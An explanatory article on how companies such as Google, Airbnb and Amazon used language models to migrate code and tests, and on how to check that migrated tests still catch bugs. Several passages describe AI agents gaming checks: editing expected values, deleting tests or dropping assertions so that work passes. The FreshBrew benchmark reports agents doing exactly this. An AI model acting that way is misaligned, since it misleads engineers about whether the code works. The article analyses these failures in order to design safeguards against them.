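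The risk is greater when people rely on the model's judgement to decide which edits to review. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a Google paper on automatic bug repair, describes a system that uses a model to filter out patches that probably don't fix the bug. The system can judge a patch against a specification written by a model, but the paper warns that the specification may be wrong. In the ID migration, people had already specified the change, which makes the edits easier to judge. Ziftci and colleagues don't report how often the model judged them correctly.

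### What builds and tests can miss

The build catches many of the mistakes that matter in this migration, such as a leftover `int toyId = toy.getToyId();`. But Java compiles that line without an error until the field changes and `getToyId` returns a 64-bit number.

Every build at Google also runs a selection of checks from Error Prone, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java code (Johnston and Tang, 2024, *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*). Some code that compiles will therefore still fail the build.

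A successful build doesn't show that a program does what its author meant. The toy-shop listing in Ziftci and colleagues' paper happens to contain an example. Its helper method shifts an ID to the right until only the first binary digit should remain, then compares the result with 1. The code compiles, but in Java, shifting a negative number this way gives −1, so the comparison fails for exactly the toys it should pick out.

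A test that checked the result for a negative ID would catch that mistake. But the sixth check runs only existing tests, so it can't catch mistakes in a file that has none. Google's reviewers are supposed to add missing tests for the lines that changed.

Running the existing tests before review is still worthwhile. Bloomberg's Python pipeline checked the packaging and ran some programs with `--help`, which prints their instructions, but did not run each project's own tests. One developer told Corchero and colleagues that a generated change had broken some unit tests and asked that the system run them first, which Bloomberg now plans to do. Its C++ pipeline already built each project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request.

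### Why the tests need large IDs

Suppose the toy shop has a method that works out the address of a toy's web page:

```java
static String pageAddress(Toy toy) {
    int id = (int) toy.getToyId();
    return "/toys/" + id;
}
```

The `(int)` is a cast, which converts a value to a 32-bit integer. It was harmless while every ID was a 32-bit integer. If the migration widens the field but leaves the cast in place, the method still compiles, because Java allows an explicit cast even when the number does not fit in 32 bits.

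A 32-bit integer has 4,294,967,296 possible values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When Java converts a larger number, it keeps only the last 32 binary digits. The result is the same as adding or subtracting 4,294,967,296 until the number falls within that range. For toy 10,000,000,001, that means subtracting it twice:

10,000,000,001 − (2 × 4,294,967,296) = 1,410,065,409

The method therefore returns the address of toy 1,410,065,409. If that toy exists, the customer sees the wrong product and the program reports no error.

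An old test might create toy 1 and expect `/toys/1`. It will pass, as would other tests with small IDs, because the cast doesn't change numbers that fit in 32 bits. Google therefore prompted the model to update the tests as well, using IDs above ten billion. The model was to change an ID of 1 to 10,000,000,001 and keep negative IDs negative. The updated test fails because it expects `/toys/10000000001` but gets `/toys/1410065409`.

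The system's search for code to migrate can also catch places where a 64-bit ID is narrowed to 32 bits. The January 2025 paper describes a pattern that finds casts such as `(int) seed.getLong()` and marks them as needing migration. Such a pattern could miss code that stores the ID in a 64-bit variable and narrows it a few lines later, so the large test IDs are still needed.

A large ID doesn't expose every leftover cast, however. The result depends on what the test checks:

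| ID in the test | ID after the cast | Same number? | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 | −5 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000,000,001 | 1,410,065,409 | No | Yes |
| −10,000,000,005 | −1,410,065,413 | No | Yes |
| 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | No | No |

The toy shop's "new" badge depends on the first binary digit of the ID, which is 1 only for negative numbers. If a cast is left in the badge code, the two IDs above that follow Google's prompt will still produce the right badge, because the cast changes the numbers but not their signs. A test with toy 3,000,000,000 would fail and reveal the cast.

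A test can also miss the fault if the program makes the same mistake twice. If the program narrows an ID both when it saves a toy and when it looks the toy up, it will save toy 10,000,000,001 under the wrong number, then search for that wrong number and find it. Saving a second toy with the ID 14,294,967,297 would expose the problem, because both IDs become 1,410,065,409 and the program can't tell the toys apart.

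Choosing such numbers requires some knowledge of the fault. Google's later JAX system instead searches for inputs that make the old and new code produce different results, according to Rogers and Ranganathan. The ID migration couldn't use this method for large IDs because the old code could not accept them.

### Trying again, giving up or repairing the edit

The system makes three attempts at each file because the model can give different answers to the same request. Google had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but the edits still varied. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 87.5% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a file that is too long for the model will fail all three times.

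When several attempts pass the checks, the system picks one at random, which makes sense only if they are equally good. If two of three passing edits remove a cast and the third leaves it in, the system has a one-in-three chance of choosing the bad one. Google's more general migration toolkit tries different prompts in parallel and scores the results. It can choose between them by their similarity to examples of the expected edit, which it measures either by comparing the text or by asking Gemini.

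Ziftci and colleagues' system discards an edited file that fails any check and marks the file for a developer to migrate by hand. The developers liked being able to run the model again on a file it had failed to edit, since a later attempt sometimes worked, but they disliked not knowing how many times to retry before migrating the file themselves.

When a build or test fails, the toolkit in the January paper can also send the model the changed files and the error message and ask for a fix. The model had trained on a large set of failed builds and tests, paired with the edits that fixed them. The paper reports that these repairs worked in "a significant number of cases" but gives no rate. The two papers may differ on repairs, as they do on search limits, because they describe different versions of the system. Bloomberg's pipelines also send errors back to the model, up to three times, and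 list any remaining warnings in the pull request.

CogniPort, the repair agent from the Arm migration, has one loop that edits code until it builds and another that edits code until a test passes. An outer loop decides which to run. The agent stops if it reaches a step limit or gives up. Christopher and colleagues tested CogniPort by undoing 245 past code changes from the migration and having it try to fix the resulting failures, and it succeeded on 30%.

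That result came from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better. But Christopher and colleagues also warn that their evaluation could count a wrong fix as a success if no test caught the mistake. They chose changes that they could undo cleanly and check with a build or test, so the result may not apply to the rest of the migration.

Google has better evidence on the safety of build repairs that developers approve. Johnston and Tang gave a random half of the company's developers access to suggested fixes for 11 weeks. They found no detectable difference between changes made with and without the fixes in how often Google had to undo them or in new failures from tools that detect problems such as memory corruption. But the system had filtered the suggestions for quality and safety, and developers could preview and reject each one. When a migration tool applies its own repairs,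 no developer approves each one, although people still review the final change.

Repair can also make the build succeed by introducing a bug. Suppose the build rejects `int id = toy.getToyId();`. The right fix is to make `id` a 64-bit variable. Adding `(int)` also removes the error, but it creates the same fault as in `pageAddress`. If the tests still use only small IDs, the repaired edit will pass the sixth check too. Google doesn't report whether its model ever did this, but a repair step for this migration should at least reject any new cast to 32 bits.

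Bloomberg avoided some of these problems in its C++ migration by giving the model less to write. The model extracted information such as the source files and libraries from each old build file, and this information was inserted into fixed templates to produce the new one. Engineers could correct a mistake in a template once instead of separately in every project.

### Good edits that failed the tests

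Some correct edits in the ID migration failed because the tests were already failing. The system treated any failure in the test run as a failure of the edit, even if the two were unrelated. Developers had to contact the code owners and wait for them to repair the old failure before making the ID change.

Running the tests before the edit as well would show which failures were new. But a test that fails both before and after an edit cannot show whether the edit damaged the code it covers. Waiting for the owners to fix the test is slower but gives better evidence.

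Stored expected outputs, which Google calls "goldens", caused a different problem. For example, a test might create a toy with ID 1, generate a web page containing that ID and compare the page with a saved copy. When the model changes the ID to 10,000,000,001, the page no longer matches the copy, so the test fails even though the edit is correct.

Developers normally update goldens with special tools, but the migration system could not run them, so people had to step in. Adding the tools would save work but create a new risk, because they usually save whatever the program now produces. If a leftover cast puts 1,410,065,409 on the page, the new golden will contain that number and the test will pass from then on. Someone needs to review the change to the saved output before accepting it.

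Google faced a similar decision in its Arm migration when programs gave slightly different results on the new processor. Christopher and colleagues put 276 code changes in a category that includes updated goldens (saved expected outputs) and altered test conditions. They describe these edits as reflecting valid differences, not bugs. Google's large-scale change tools generated 3% of the 276 changes, compared with 95% of the changes to build and release settings.

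### When the model changes both the code and its tests

The large-ID method requires the model to edit tests, and those edits can hide its mistakes. In the `pageAddress` example, the model could leave the cast in place and change the test's expected address to `/toys/1410065409`, and the code would still build and pass the test. It could also delete the test. The fourth check might catch that, but the build and test run would not.

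*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents move 228 public Java projects from Java 8 to newer versions. An agent could appear to succeed by deleting a failing test or the part of the program that the test covered. A migration therefore counted as a success only if the project compiled, passed all its original tests unchanged, and lost no more than five percentage points of test coverage.

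They chose the five-point limit after examining 50 migration attempts. Legitimate changes reduced coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop above five points came from an agent that had cheated. Many cheating attempts stayed below five points, so the limit catches only the more obvious cases. It would not catch a wrong expected address, because the test still runs the same lines.

Google could not forbid changes to the tests, since the old ones use small IDs, so it limits the risk in other ways. The prompt specifies how the numbers should change, so a reviewer has reason to look more closely if an ID of 1 becomes anything other than 10,000,000,001. The test run can include tests in other files that the model did not edit. The developer running the migration and the code owners also read the code and test changes together.

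Data from ordinary development suggests that agents don't generally get their changes accepted by removing tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Those made with an agent's help were more likely to add tests than those with no detectable agent involvement, and less likely to modify or delete them. Their odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. But the study covers only merged changes, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected for tampering with the tests. The ID migration also required changes to existing tests, which most ordinary changes don't.

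A team could add two safeguards that Google's papers don't describe. The first is to run the original tests, which the model hasn't changed, against the new code before accepting the model's versions of the tests. Many of the original tests would still compile, because Java lets a program pass a 32-bit number where a method expects a 64-bit one. The second is to deliberately put a cast back into the migrated code and run the new tests. If those tests still pass, they wouldn't have caught the cast had the model left it in.

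## Migrating the tests themselves

In the ID migration, Google could run a program's existing tests to see whether an edit had broken it. That check is much less useful when the model is rewriting the tests themselves. The production code stays the same, so a correct new test should pass, but so will one that no longer checks anything. Running the new tests on a working program doesn't show whether they would fail on a broken one.

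*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, notes that a test migration may have to preserve the meaning of the assertions, the setup and the rules of the framework. An assertion is the part of a test that compares a result with the expected one and fails the test if they differ. The framework's rules determine, among other things, which methods are tests.

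Because migrating tests leaves the production code unchanged, a team can run the old and new tests on the same program and compare them. Airbnb and Google describe in detail how they got the new tests to pass, but say little about comparing them with the old ones.

### Airbnb's pipeline

Airbnb's engineers first tried the conversion in mid-2023, when a hackathon team used language models to move hundreds of test files from Enzyme to React Testing Library in a few days. In 2024 they built a pipeline for all of the nearly 3,500 files. Covey-Brandt describes it as a series of steps, and a file could move on only after passing the check for its current step:

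1. The model rewrites the Enzyme tests for React Testing Library.
2. Jest, the program that runs the tests, runs the new file, and the model tries to fix any failures.
3. A linter looks for common mistakes and poor style, the TypeScript compiler checks the types, and the model tries to fix whatever they report.
4. The pipeline marks the file as complete.

When a check failed, the pipeline sent the model the errors and the latest version of the file, then ran the check again. It repeated this until the file passed or reached a limit the engineers had set. The engineers found that retrying helped more than rewording the prompt. Most of the simple and moderately complex files that succeeded did so within ten attempts.

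Harder files needed more context. By the end, the prompts contained 40,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and drew on up to 50 related files. Each prompt included the component's source code, the test file, the current errors, other tests from the same directory and general advice on the migration. The engineers also wrote example conversions by hand. Covey-Brandt attributes most of the improvement to choosing the right related files.

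The four-hour bulk run finished 75% of the files and left nearly 900 incomplete. To show where these were stuck, the pipeline added a status comment to each file. In Covey-Brandt's example, the Enzyme step is done, eight of ten tests pass in Jest, none are skipped, and the lint and type checks are still pending. Engineers could then rerun only the files stuck at a particular step.

The engineers worked through the remaining files in a loop they called "sample, tune, sweep". They ran the pipeline on all the unfinished files, looked for a common problem and picked five to ten files that showed it. After changing the prompts or scripts, they retried those files, then reran everything. Four days of this brought the total to 97%. By then the pipeline had retried many of the difficult files 50 to 100 times, so the engineers spent another week finishing the rest by hand, starting from the model's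 failed versions.

Covey-Brandt reports that Airbnb's migrated tests still check the behaviour the originals were written to check, and that Airbnb kept its "overall code coverage". He gives no coverage figures or minimum threshold, and doesn't say whether anyone read the files that passed automatically. Even if overall coverage stayed level, coverage of one component could have fallen while another's rose.

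The number of retries makes this omission more important. Suppose the model cannot convert a difficult test properly, but in 1% of its attempts it drops the difficult assertion and the test passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one such test is:

- 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in ten attempts
- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts

The pipeline stops retrying once the file passes, so it would keep the weakened test. The 1% is an invented figure, but a file that passes on its 80th attempt is worth reading more closely than one that passes on its first. A team that records the number of attempts can use it to choose which files to read.

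### Google's JUnit tests

Google's move from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 was easier because the two versions of the library are similar. An engineer can convert a file fairly easily, but *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* explains that there were too many edge cases for fixed rules alone.

The prompt gave the model much the same instructions a person would follow: replace the old imports, stop the test class from extending JUnit 3's `TestCase`, label the class to run with JUnit 4 and add `@Test` to each test method. Google used a version of Gemini trained further on Google's own code, which already contained many JUnit 4 tests. The toolkit then tested and repaired the converted files as it did in Google's other migrations.

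In three months, Google migrated 5,359 files and modified more than 149,000 lines, or about 28 lines per file. It limited the number of changes each week so that reviewers could keep up. About 87% of the code the model wrote entered the codebase unchanged.

That percentage is good evidence that the tool saved work, but weaker evidence that the tests are as good as before. If the model left out an annotation and the reviewer didn't notice, the surrounding code would still count as committed unchanged.

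A good conversion can also change what a test accepts. In one of Google's examples, a test checks that the program rejects an invalid experiment name. The old version loaded the configuration and set the invalid name in the same `try` block, and passed if either call threw the expected exception. The new version loads the configuration first, then uses `assertThrows` to check only the call that sets the name. This is a better test because an error in loading the configuration can no longer make it pass.

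### A test that stops running

JUnit 3 finds tests by name. As Error Prone's *JUnit3TestNotRun* explains, a test method must be public and non-static, and its name must begin with "test". Here are two JUnit 3 tests for the invoice example, with the imports left out:

```java
public class InvoicesTest extends TestCase {
    public void testDueDate() {
        assertEquals(LocalDate.of(2025, 3, 31),
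            Invoices.dueDate(LocalDate.of(2025, 3, 1)));
    }

    public void testDueDateAcrossNewYear() {
        assertEquals(LocalDate.of(2026, 1, 14),
            Invoices.dueDate(LocalDate.of(2025, 12, 15)));
    }
}
```

JUnit 4 ignores the names and looks for `@Test`. Suppose the model converts the class but forgets one annotation:

```java
@RunWith(JUnit4.class)
public class InvoicesTest {
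    @Test
    public void testDueDate() {
        assertEquals(LocalDate.of(2025, 3, 31),
            Invoices.dueDate(LocalDate.of(2025, 3, 1)));
    }

    public void testDueDateAcrossNewYear() {
        assertEquals(LocalDate.of(2026, 1, 14),
            Invoices.dueDate(LocalDate.of(2025, 12, 15)));
    }
}
```

The file compiles, and JUnit runs `testDueDate`, which passes. The New Year test is now an ordinary method that nothing calls. If both annotations were missing, JUnit 4 would report an error because the class would have no tests to run. The mistake is therefore easier to miss when the model gets most of the file right.

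A reviewer could easily overlook it too. The New Year method hasn't changed, so a tool that highlights edited lines would show nothing there.

Error Prone has a check for this mistake, which reports methods that look like JUnit 4 tests but have no `@Test`. Google's migration paper doesn't mention whether its builds included it. The check also depends on the rest of the conversion. If a class still extends `TestCase`, it is unclear which version of JUnit will run it, so Error Prone skips its additional JUnit 4 checks. JUnit 4 may also not call the code that such a class inherits for cleaning up after a test or verifying its results.

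### A test that stops checking

The Enzyme migration carries a different risk, because the new test may look nothing like the old one. *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, shows a simple button test written for both libraries, and the two versions share only their imports. A reviewer therefore can't compare them line by line.

Suppose an online shop disables its Pay button while a payment is going through, so that customers don't pay twice. An Enzyme test might check it like this:

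```jsx
it('disables the Pay button while a payment is pending', () => {
  const page = mount(<Checkout pending={true} />);
  expect(page.find('button').prop('disabled')).toBe(true);
});
```

React Testing Library has no `prop` method. If the model keeps that call, the test will fail, and on the next attempt the model might get it to pass by dropping the assertion:

```jsx
it('disables the Pay button while a payment is pending', () => {
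  render(<Checkout pending={true} />);
  screen.getByRole('button', { name: 'Pay' });
});
```

The last line finds the button and throws an error if it isn't there, so the test does still check something. But it will pass whether or not the button is disabled, despite its name. The line should have been:

```jsx
expect(screen.getByRole('button', { name: 'Pay' }).disabled).toBe(true);
```

This file could pass every step in Airbnb's pipeline. A linter can require every test to contain an assertion, but Covey-Brandt doesn't list Airbnb's lint rules. Even with such a rule, the model could pass by asserting that the button exists, which `getByRole` already checks.

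Some Enzyme tests also have no exact equivalent in React Testing Library. An Enzyme test might read a menu component's internal state to see whether the menu is open, while a React Testing Library test would normally look for the menu on the page. Someone has to decide whether the new test checks the behaviour the old one was meant to check.

### Comparing the old tests with the new

The table shows which comparisons would reveal the fault in each example.

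| Comparison | JUnit test without `@Test` | React test without its assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the new test run | Misses it: the remaining test passes | Misses it: the test passes |
| Number of tests run | Catches it: two before, one after | Misses it: one before and one after |
| Assertions in the file | Misses it: both are still there | Catches it: one before, none after |
| Test coverage | Misses it: the remaining test runs the same line | Misses it: the test still displays the component |
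| Deliberately broken code | Catches it if the fault affects only the New Year test | Catches it if the fault leaves the button enabled |

Counting the tests that run is easy and ought to be routine. The team should record the count before the migration, because the old file may be gone afterwards. Airbnb's status comment already included the total and the number skipped, so comparing them with the counts from the Enzyme run would have taken little extra work. Covey-Brandt doesn't mention such a comparison.

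A lower test count isn't always a mistake. In its migration instructions, the software company Elastic tells an agent to remove tests of elements that never appear on the page, and to leave a comment explaining why. A team that requires a reason for each deletion can accept ones like these without losing track of the others.

Counting assertions is less reliable, since one framework may need three lines to check what another checks in one, but it still gives reviewers a list of files to look at. Milanese found that tests added with an agent's help were more likely to contain an assertion or some other way of judging the result, so agents don't seem generally prone to leaving them out. But those tests were new, not converted from old ones.

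Coverage can show that a test has stopped running, provided no other test runs the same code, but it can't show whether a test checks the result. In *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models*, Alves, Montandon and Hora (2026) nevertheless treat unchanged coverage as a sign that a migrated test has kept its intent. They had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models, attempt 40 real migrations from unittest to Pytest, two Python testing frameworks. Different prompts and settings produced 480 versions, and 233 of them (48.5%) passed.

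Coverage stayed the same in every successful case, but Alves and colleagues measured it across each whole project while replacing only one test at a time with its migrated version. Other tests may run most or all of the same lines, so project-wide coverage could easily stay the same even if the migrated test ran less code than the original.

Some of the failures arose because the model had moved functions out of their classes, so the framework could no longer find them as tests. The researchers could see this because they recorded a result for each migrated test. If a run of thousands of tests reports only failures, a missing test might go unnoticed.

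### Breaking the program on purpose

Running both the old and the converted tests on deliberately broken code, like the ID code with a cast put back, comes closest to checking whether the converted tests still catch the same bugs. Engineers call this mutation testing and each broken version a mutant. In the checkout example, a mutant might leave the Pay button enabled at all times. The old test fails on that mutant but the converted one passes, so the migration has lost a check.

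The choice of mutant matters. If someone changes the 30 days in `dueDate` to 31, `testDueDate` will fail both before and after the migration, and the missing New Year test will go unnoticed. This mutant would expose it:

```java
return issued.withDayOfMonth(issued.getDayOfMonth() + 30);
```

For 1 March, the method still returns 31 March. For 15 December, it tries to use 45 as the day of the month, and Java throws an error. Only the New Year test catches this error, so the old tests fail and the new ones pass.

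Google already uses mutation testing widely. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a system that had processed almost 17 million mutants across 760,000 code changes. To keep the work manageable, the system creates mutants only in the lines that a change touches. If a project has opted in, it shows reviewers some of the mutants that the tests missed, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). A test migration changes no production code, so a system that works this way would have no suitable lines to mutate. The team would have to mutate the code that the old tests cover instead.

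Language models can help make the mutants. Foster, Harper and Gulati (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used one to create 9,095 mutants related to privacy, then generated 571 tests to catch faults that existing tests had missed. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. Meta's detector found only 47% of these when run on the raw mutants, but 96% after simple preprocessing.

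A migration team can largely avoid this problem by running each mutant against both sets of tests and looking only at those that the old tests catch and the new ones miss. A mutant that doesn't change the code's behavior will pass both. Some of the differences will be acceptable, especially with Enzyme, where an old test may fail because of an internal change that users can't see. But the team will have only a short list of losses to judge, and can use a sample of files if running every file costs too much.

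### How other firms checked their tests

Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes the same migration as Airbnb's, done with a simpler setup. Up to four agents worked in different directories from a five-sentence prompt, with type checks, a linter and tests to catch mistakes. According to Gergely, Asana started with more than 4,000 files and migrated about a quarter of them in an earlier effort. The rest took about a week and a half of engineering time. HubSpot spent two and a half years moving more than 76,000 tests off Enzyme with almost no automation.

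Asana defined "done" as "no more Enzyme". This is easy to verify, but deleting every Enzyme test would also satisfy it. In its prompt, Asana told the agents to follow the codebase's existing practices but did not specifically ask them to preserve assertions or coverage. Asana reports that coverage improved, but gives no figures.

Human review was therefore the main protection against weakened tests. OpenAI, which supplied the agents, reports in its customer story *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. If one person reviewed about 3,000 files in ten working days, they would have covered about 300 a day, with little time to compare each old test with its replacement.

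Uber took a more cautious approach when it moved tests from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5. In *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale*, Mishra and Vejju (2026) report that the company migrated over 75,000 test classes in four months. They write that an attempt to have AI migrate the files failed. Uber used OpenRewrite, a rule-based tool, for the edits and AI only to debug build and test failures. Gergely nevertheless counts this among migrations made practical by AI.

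The tool first excluded any file with features that its rules couldn't handle, to avoid leaving a mixture of JUnit 4 and JUnit 5. It then built and ran the tests. Uber's wider checks added integration tests, a linter and a coverage requirement, although Mishra and Vejju don't give the threshold. If a converted test failed, Uber reverted the file to JUnit 4. This left more old tests in place, but it avoided the pressure to keep changing a test until it passed. Uber could do this because its test runner supports both versions.

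Slack also had to leave Enzyme, with more than 15,000 tests to convert. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes converting them with a combination of fixed rules and a language model. The prompt required the model to keep the number of tests in each file and their names unchanged. This instruction addresses lost tests, but the model might not follow it, and Slack doesn't describe counting the tests separately afterwards. The Pay button test would meet both requirements.

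Slack had both the model and its own developers convert nine files, then judged the model's versions on criteria that included imports, logic and assertions. About 80% of the content was correct. In a larger sample of roughly 2,300 tests, only about 500 ran and passed. These results are compatible because one wrong import can stop a mostly correct file from running. Slack also had people check the generated code before merging it.

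Salesforce made the closest comparison of old and new tests when it moved 57,000 tests from a framework called xUnit to Jest. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari report in *Need for AI Speed* that the company kept all the original test files, had an engineer review the generated tests, and then ran both sets for every deployment for two months. Testing Library's *Migrate from Enzyme* similarly recommends keeping both libraries while porting tests one at a time, which would allow the same comparison.

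Running both sets of tests works like mutation testing with real mistakes. If a developer breaks the program and only the old test fails, the new test no longer checks something that the old one did. Patnaik and colleagues report that the parallel runs caught problems that reviewers had missed, though they don't say how many. Disagreements between the two sets are better evidence of the tests' quality than the 99.9% pass rate that they also cite as proof. But the parallel runs covered only the faults that developers happened to introduce in two months, so a new test for a rare failure might have passed throughout even if it couldn't detect that failure.

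## Upgrading Java applications at Amazon

Much of the code in a Java 8 application can stay as it is in Java 17, so the difficulty often comes from the application's dependencies, the libraries it relies on. A library written for Java 8 may use a feature that Java 17 no longer has. The firm then needs a newer version of the library and may have to change its own code to work with it.

Amazon upgraded its applications with Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant that AWS sells. Its Java upgrade feature began as a preview in 2023. AWS's *Upgrade your Java applications with Amazon Q Code Transformation (preview)* (2023) explains that the feature combines language models with parts of OpenRewrite, the rule-based tool that Uber used for its JUnit tests. AWS doesn't say how much of the editing each does, so Amazon's results can't show how well a language model would have done alone.

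### How the tool upgrades an application

AWS sets out the process in its documentation from January 2026:

1. The tool builds the project on the developer's computer and packages the source code, dependencies and build logs.
2. It builds the project again on AWS's servers and writes a plan, which lists new library versions, major code changes and replacements for outdated code.
3. It edits the code in stages. After each stage, the developer's computer builds the project and runs its existing unit tests, and the tool tries to fix any errors.
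4. It writes a summary that gives the result of the final build and explains how the changes differ from the plan.
5. The developer reads the edits and decides whether to accept them. Until then, the project's own files stay as they were.

Building the application on the developer's computer lets the tests use private resources, such as a company database, that AWS's servers may not be able to reach.

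In a small example from the preview post, the tool moved a project to a newer version of Lombok, a library that generates routine Java code. That version favoured a label called `@With` over the older `@Wither`, so the tool also changed the label in the project's own code.

Comparing the final changes with the plan helps a developer spot missing work. If the tool abandoned a planned library upgrade, the summary should show that. But the tool bases its plan on a first build of the project, so a problem that doesn't show up in that build may be missing from both the plan and the summary.

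A successful final build can also be weaker evidence of a finished upgrade than it looks. In AWS's *Announcing support for upgrades to Java 21 in Amazon Q Developer* (2025), the tool's recommendations include re-enabling plugins for Maven, a program that builds Java projects. Maven plugins carry out steps such as running tests or checking style. The recommendation implies that some plugins were off when the upgrade finished. AWS doesn't name them, but a developer who accepted the edits and ignored the advice could end up with a build that checks less than the old one did.

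### Libraries that the upgrade can leave behind

The separate run for library upgrades can cover all third-party libraries or only those that a developer lists in a file. The documentation is not entirely clear about which library upgrades belong to the first run, because it also names about 30 libraries and frameworks that the tool tries to move to their latest major versions during the Java upgrade. A major version is the first number in a version such as 3.2, and a new one often requires changes to the code that uses the library. Developers therefore have to check the summary to see which libraries the tool upgraded.

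A firm's internal libraries are harder to upgrade. A public library may already have a version for Java 17, but a firm has to upgrade its internal libraries itself, and many applications may depend on the same one. AWS warns that the tool does not guarantee these upgrades and performs worse on internal and less common libraries.

One financial firm spent about three weeks preparing for this problem. It identified the internal libraries its applications shared and upgraded many of them, partly with the tool and partly by hand. Twenty developers then upgraded 20 production applications in a two-day workshop. AWS reports that the firm saved 42% of the time, but doesn't say whether that includes the three weeks of preparation. An insurance company that tried the tool on four applications saved 36%, and developers still had to do the rest of the work to make the code build and run correctly.

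Amazon's own teams had more help than these customers. The central team that ran the upgrade campaigns also managed the company's build system and supplied tools for some of the manual work. It estimated how much engineering work each application would still need after the automatic upgrade, then assigned that work to the team that owned it, with a deadline. Amazon therefore expected people to finish some upgrades, and its count of upgraded applications may include many that the tool could not complete alone.

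### What Amazon reported

AWS first gave internal figures in its 2023 preview post, reporting that five people had upgraded 1,000 production applications from Java 8 to Java 17 in two days. The average upgrade took ten minutes and the longest took less than an hour.

This is good evidence of speed, though AWS doesn't say how difficult the applications were. It is weaker evidence of careful checking, because if the five people shared the work equally and each worked eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes per application. The owners may have reviewed the changes separately, but AWS doesn't mention it. AWS also doesn't report the number of attempts, so the failure rate could have been anywhere from zero to quite high.

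Jassy made the larger claims in August 2024. His total of 30,000 applications comes from an earnings call on 1 August, where he said "over 30,000", according to the transcript in *Amazon Q2 2024 sees 11% revenue rise, AWS and AI growth* (2024). His claim about more than half of Amazon's production Java systems comes from a LinkedIn post that Business Insider dates to 22 August. He also wrote in the post that developers had shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews without further changes, and that the work had saved an estimated 4,500 developer-years.

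The share of production systems upgraded is the closest thing to a completion figure. If Jassy's 30,000 applications were about half of the total, roughly 30,000 more remained. But the upgraded applications may still use old libraries, and Amazon hasn't published how many it rolled back after a fault or which applications the central team left out of the campaigns.

The 79% is the share of code reviews produced by the tool that developers shipped without changes. The other 21% may have shipped after small corrections or never shipped at all, and the figure may leave out applications for which the tool produced no usable change. A high acceptance rate can mean that the edits were good or that developers didn't look at them closely. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a paper about software teams' dependence on AI, notes that Amazon presented acceptance itself as an achievement.

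### Where the 4,500 years come from

Jassy put the usual time for a manual upgrade at 50 developer-days. With 250 working days in a year, his two figures imply a number of applications:

4,500 years × 250 days ÷ 50 days per application = 22,500 applications

That fits AWS's "tens of thousands" of applications but is below Jassy's 30,000, which would have saved 6,000 developer-years. The difference may come from rounding or from a different assumption about the length of a developer-year, which Amazon doesn't define.

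AWS's stated method, which allows a day or more for each dependency, gives a similar result. At exactly one day each, 4,500 years would represent 1,125,000 dependency upgrades, or about 37 for each of 30,000 applications. That is also plausible, since AWS says many applications had dozens. With either method, the 4,500 years look like a count multiplied by an assumed time for manual work.

The total depends heavily on how long a manual upgrade is assumed to take. In its 2023 post, AWS wrote that developers "could spend two to three days" on each application, but it also referred to manual upgrades taking "days or weeks". The financial firm saved 24 hours per application, or 42%, which implies that a manual upgrade would have taken about 57 hours, or roughly seven eight-hour days. The table applies each estimate to 30,000 applications, before subtracting the time people spent using the tool.

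| Basis for the manual cost | Days per application | Work avoided on 30,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2023 | 2 to 3 | 240 to 360 years |
| Financial firm that used the tool | About 7 | About 850 years |
| Jassy, 2024 | 50 | 6,000 years |

Some of this difference may be real, because the applications in the early examples could have been much simpler than Amazon's average application. AWS calls its estimate conservative. But the saving can change by a factor of 20 without any change in how finished the applications are, so it doesn't measure completion.

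### How MigrationBench defines a finished upgrade

Researchers at AWS have published a much more precise standard than the one in Amazon's internal claims. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 open-source Java 8 projects with tests, then chose 300 of the larger and more difficult ones for their main experiments. They check an upgrade to Java 17 against five conditions:

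1. The project builds and passes all its existing tests on Java 17.
2. The compiled files are in Java 17's format.
3. The test methods have the same names as before.
4. At least as many tests run as before.
5. The project's dependencies have reached their latest stable major versions.

A "minimal migration" meets the first four conditions, and a "maximal migration" meets all five.

The second condition is necessary because Java 17's compiler can produce files in Java 8's format if the project's settings specify it. A project could pass all its tests on Java 17 before anyone had changed its target version. The format is easy to check because each compiled file contains a format number, 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17.

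The third and fourth conditions stop an agent from passing by removing tests. Comparing test names reveals a deleted or renamed test, and counting the tests that run reveals a test the agent disabled in the project's settings. Neither check would catch the Pay button test that lost its assertion.

For the fifth condition, Liu and colleagues set required versions, as of November 2024, for the 240 most common dependencies in the 300 projects. They run Maven to find which version a project actually uses, because one library can bring in another that the project's own settings don't list.

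Most of the experiments used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Liu and colleagues also tried OpenRewrite on its own:

| Method | Minimal migration | Maximal migration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite, with no language model | 16.33% | 2.00% |
| Agent with instructions to make the build and tests pass | 71.67% | 15.33% |
| The same agent, with an added instruction to update dependencies | Not tested | 45.67% |
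| The same again, with a tool for looking up versions | Not tested | 53.33% |
| Fixed tool updates dependencies, then the agent repairs the code | Not tested | 53.33% |

The only agent tested on both minimal and maximal migration completed 215 minimal migrations and 46 maximal ones. The gap looks fairly small in the paper's abstract, which gives success rates of 71.67% for minimal migration and 53.33% for maximal migration, but those figures come from different agents.

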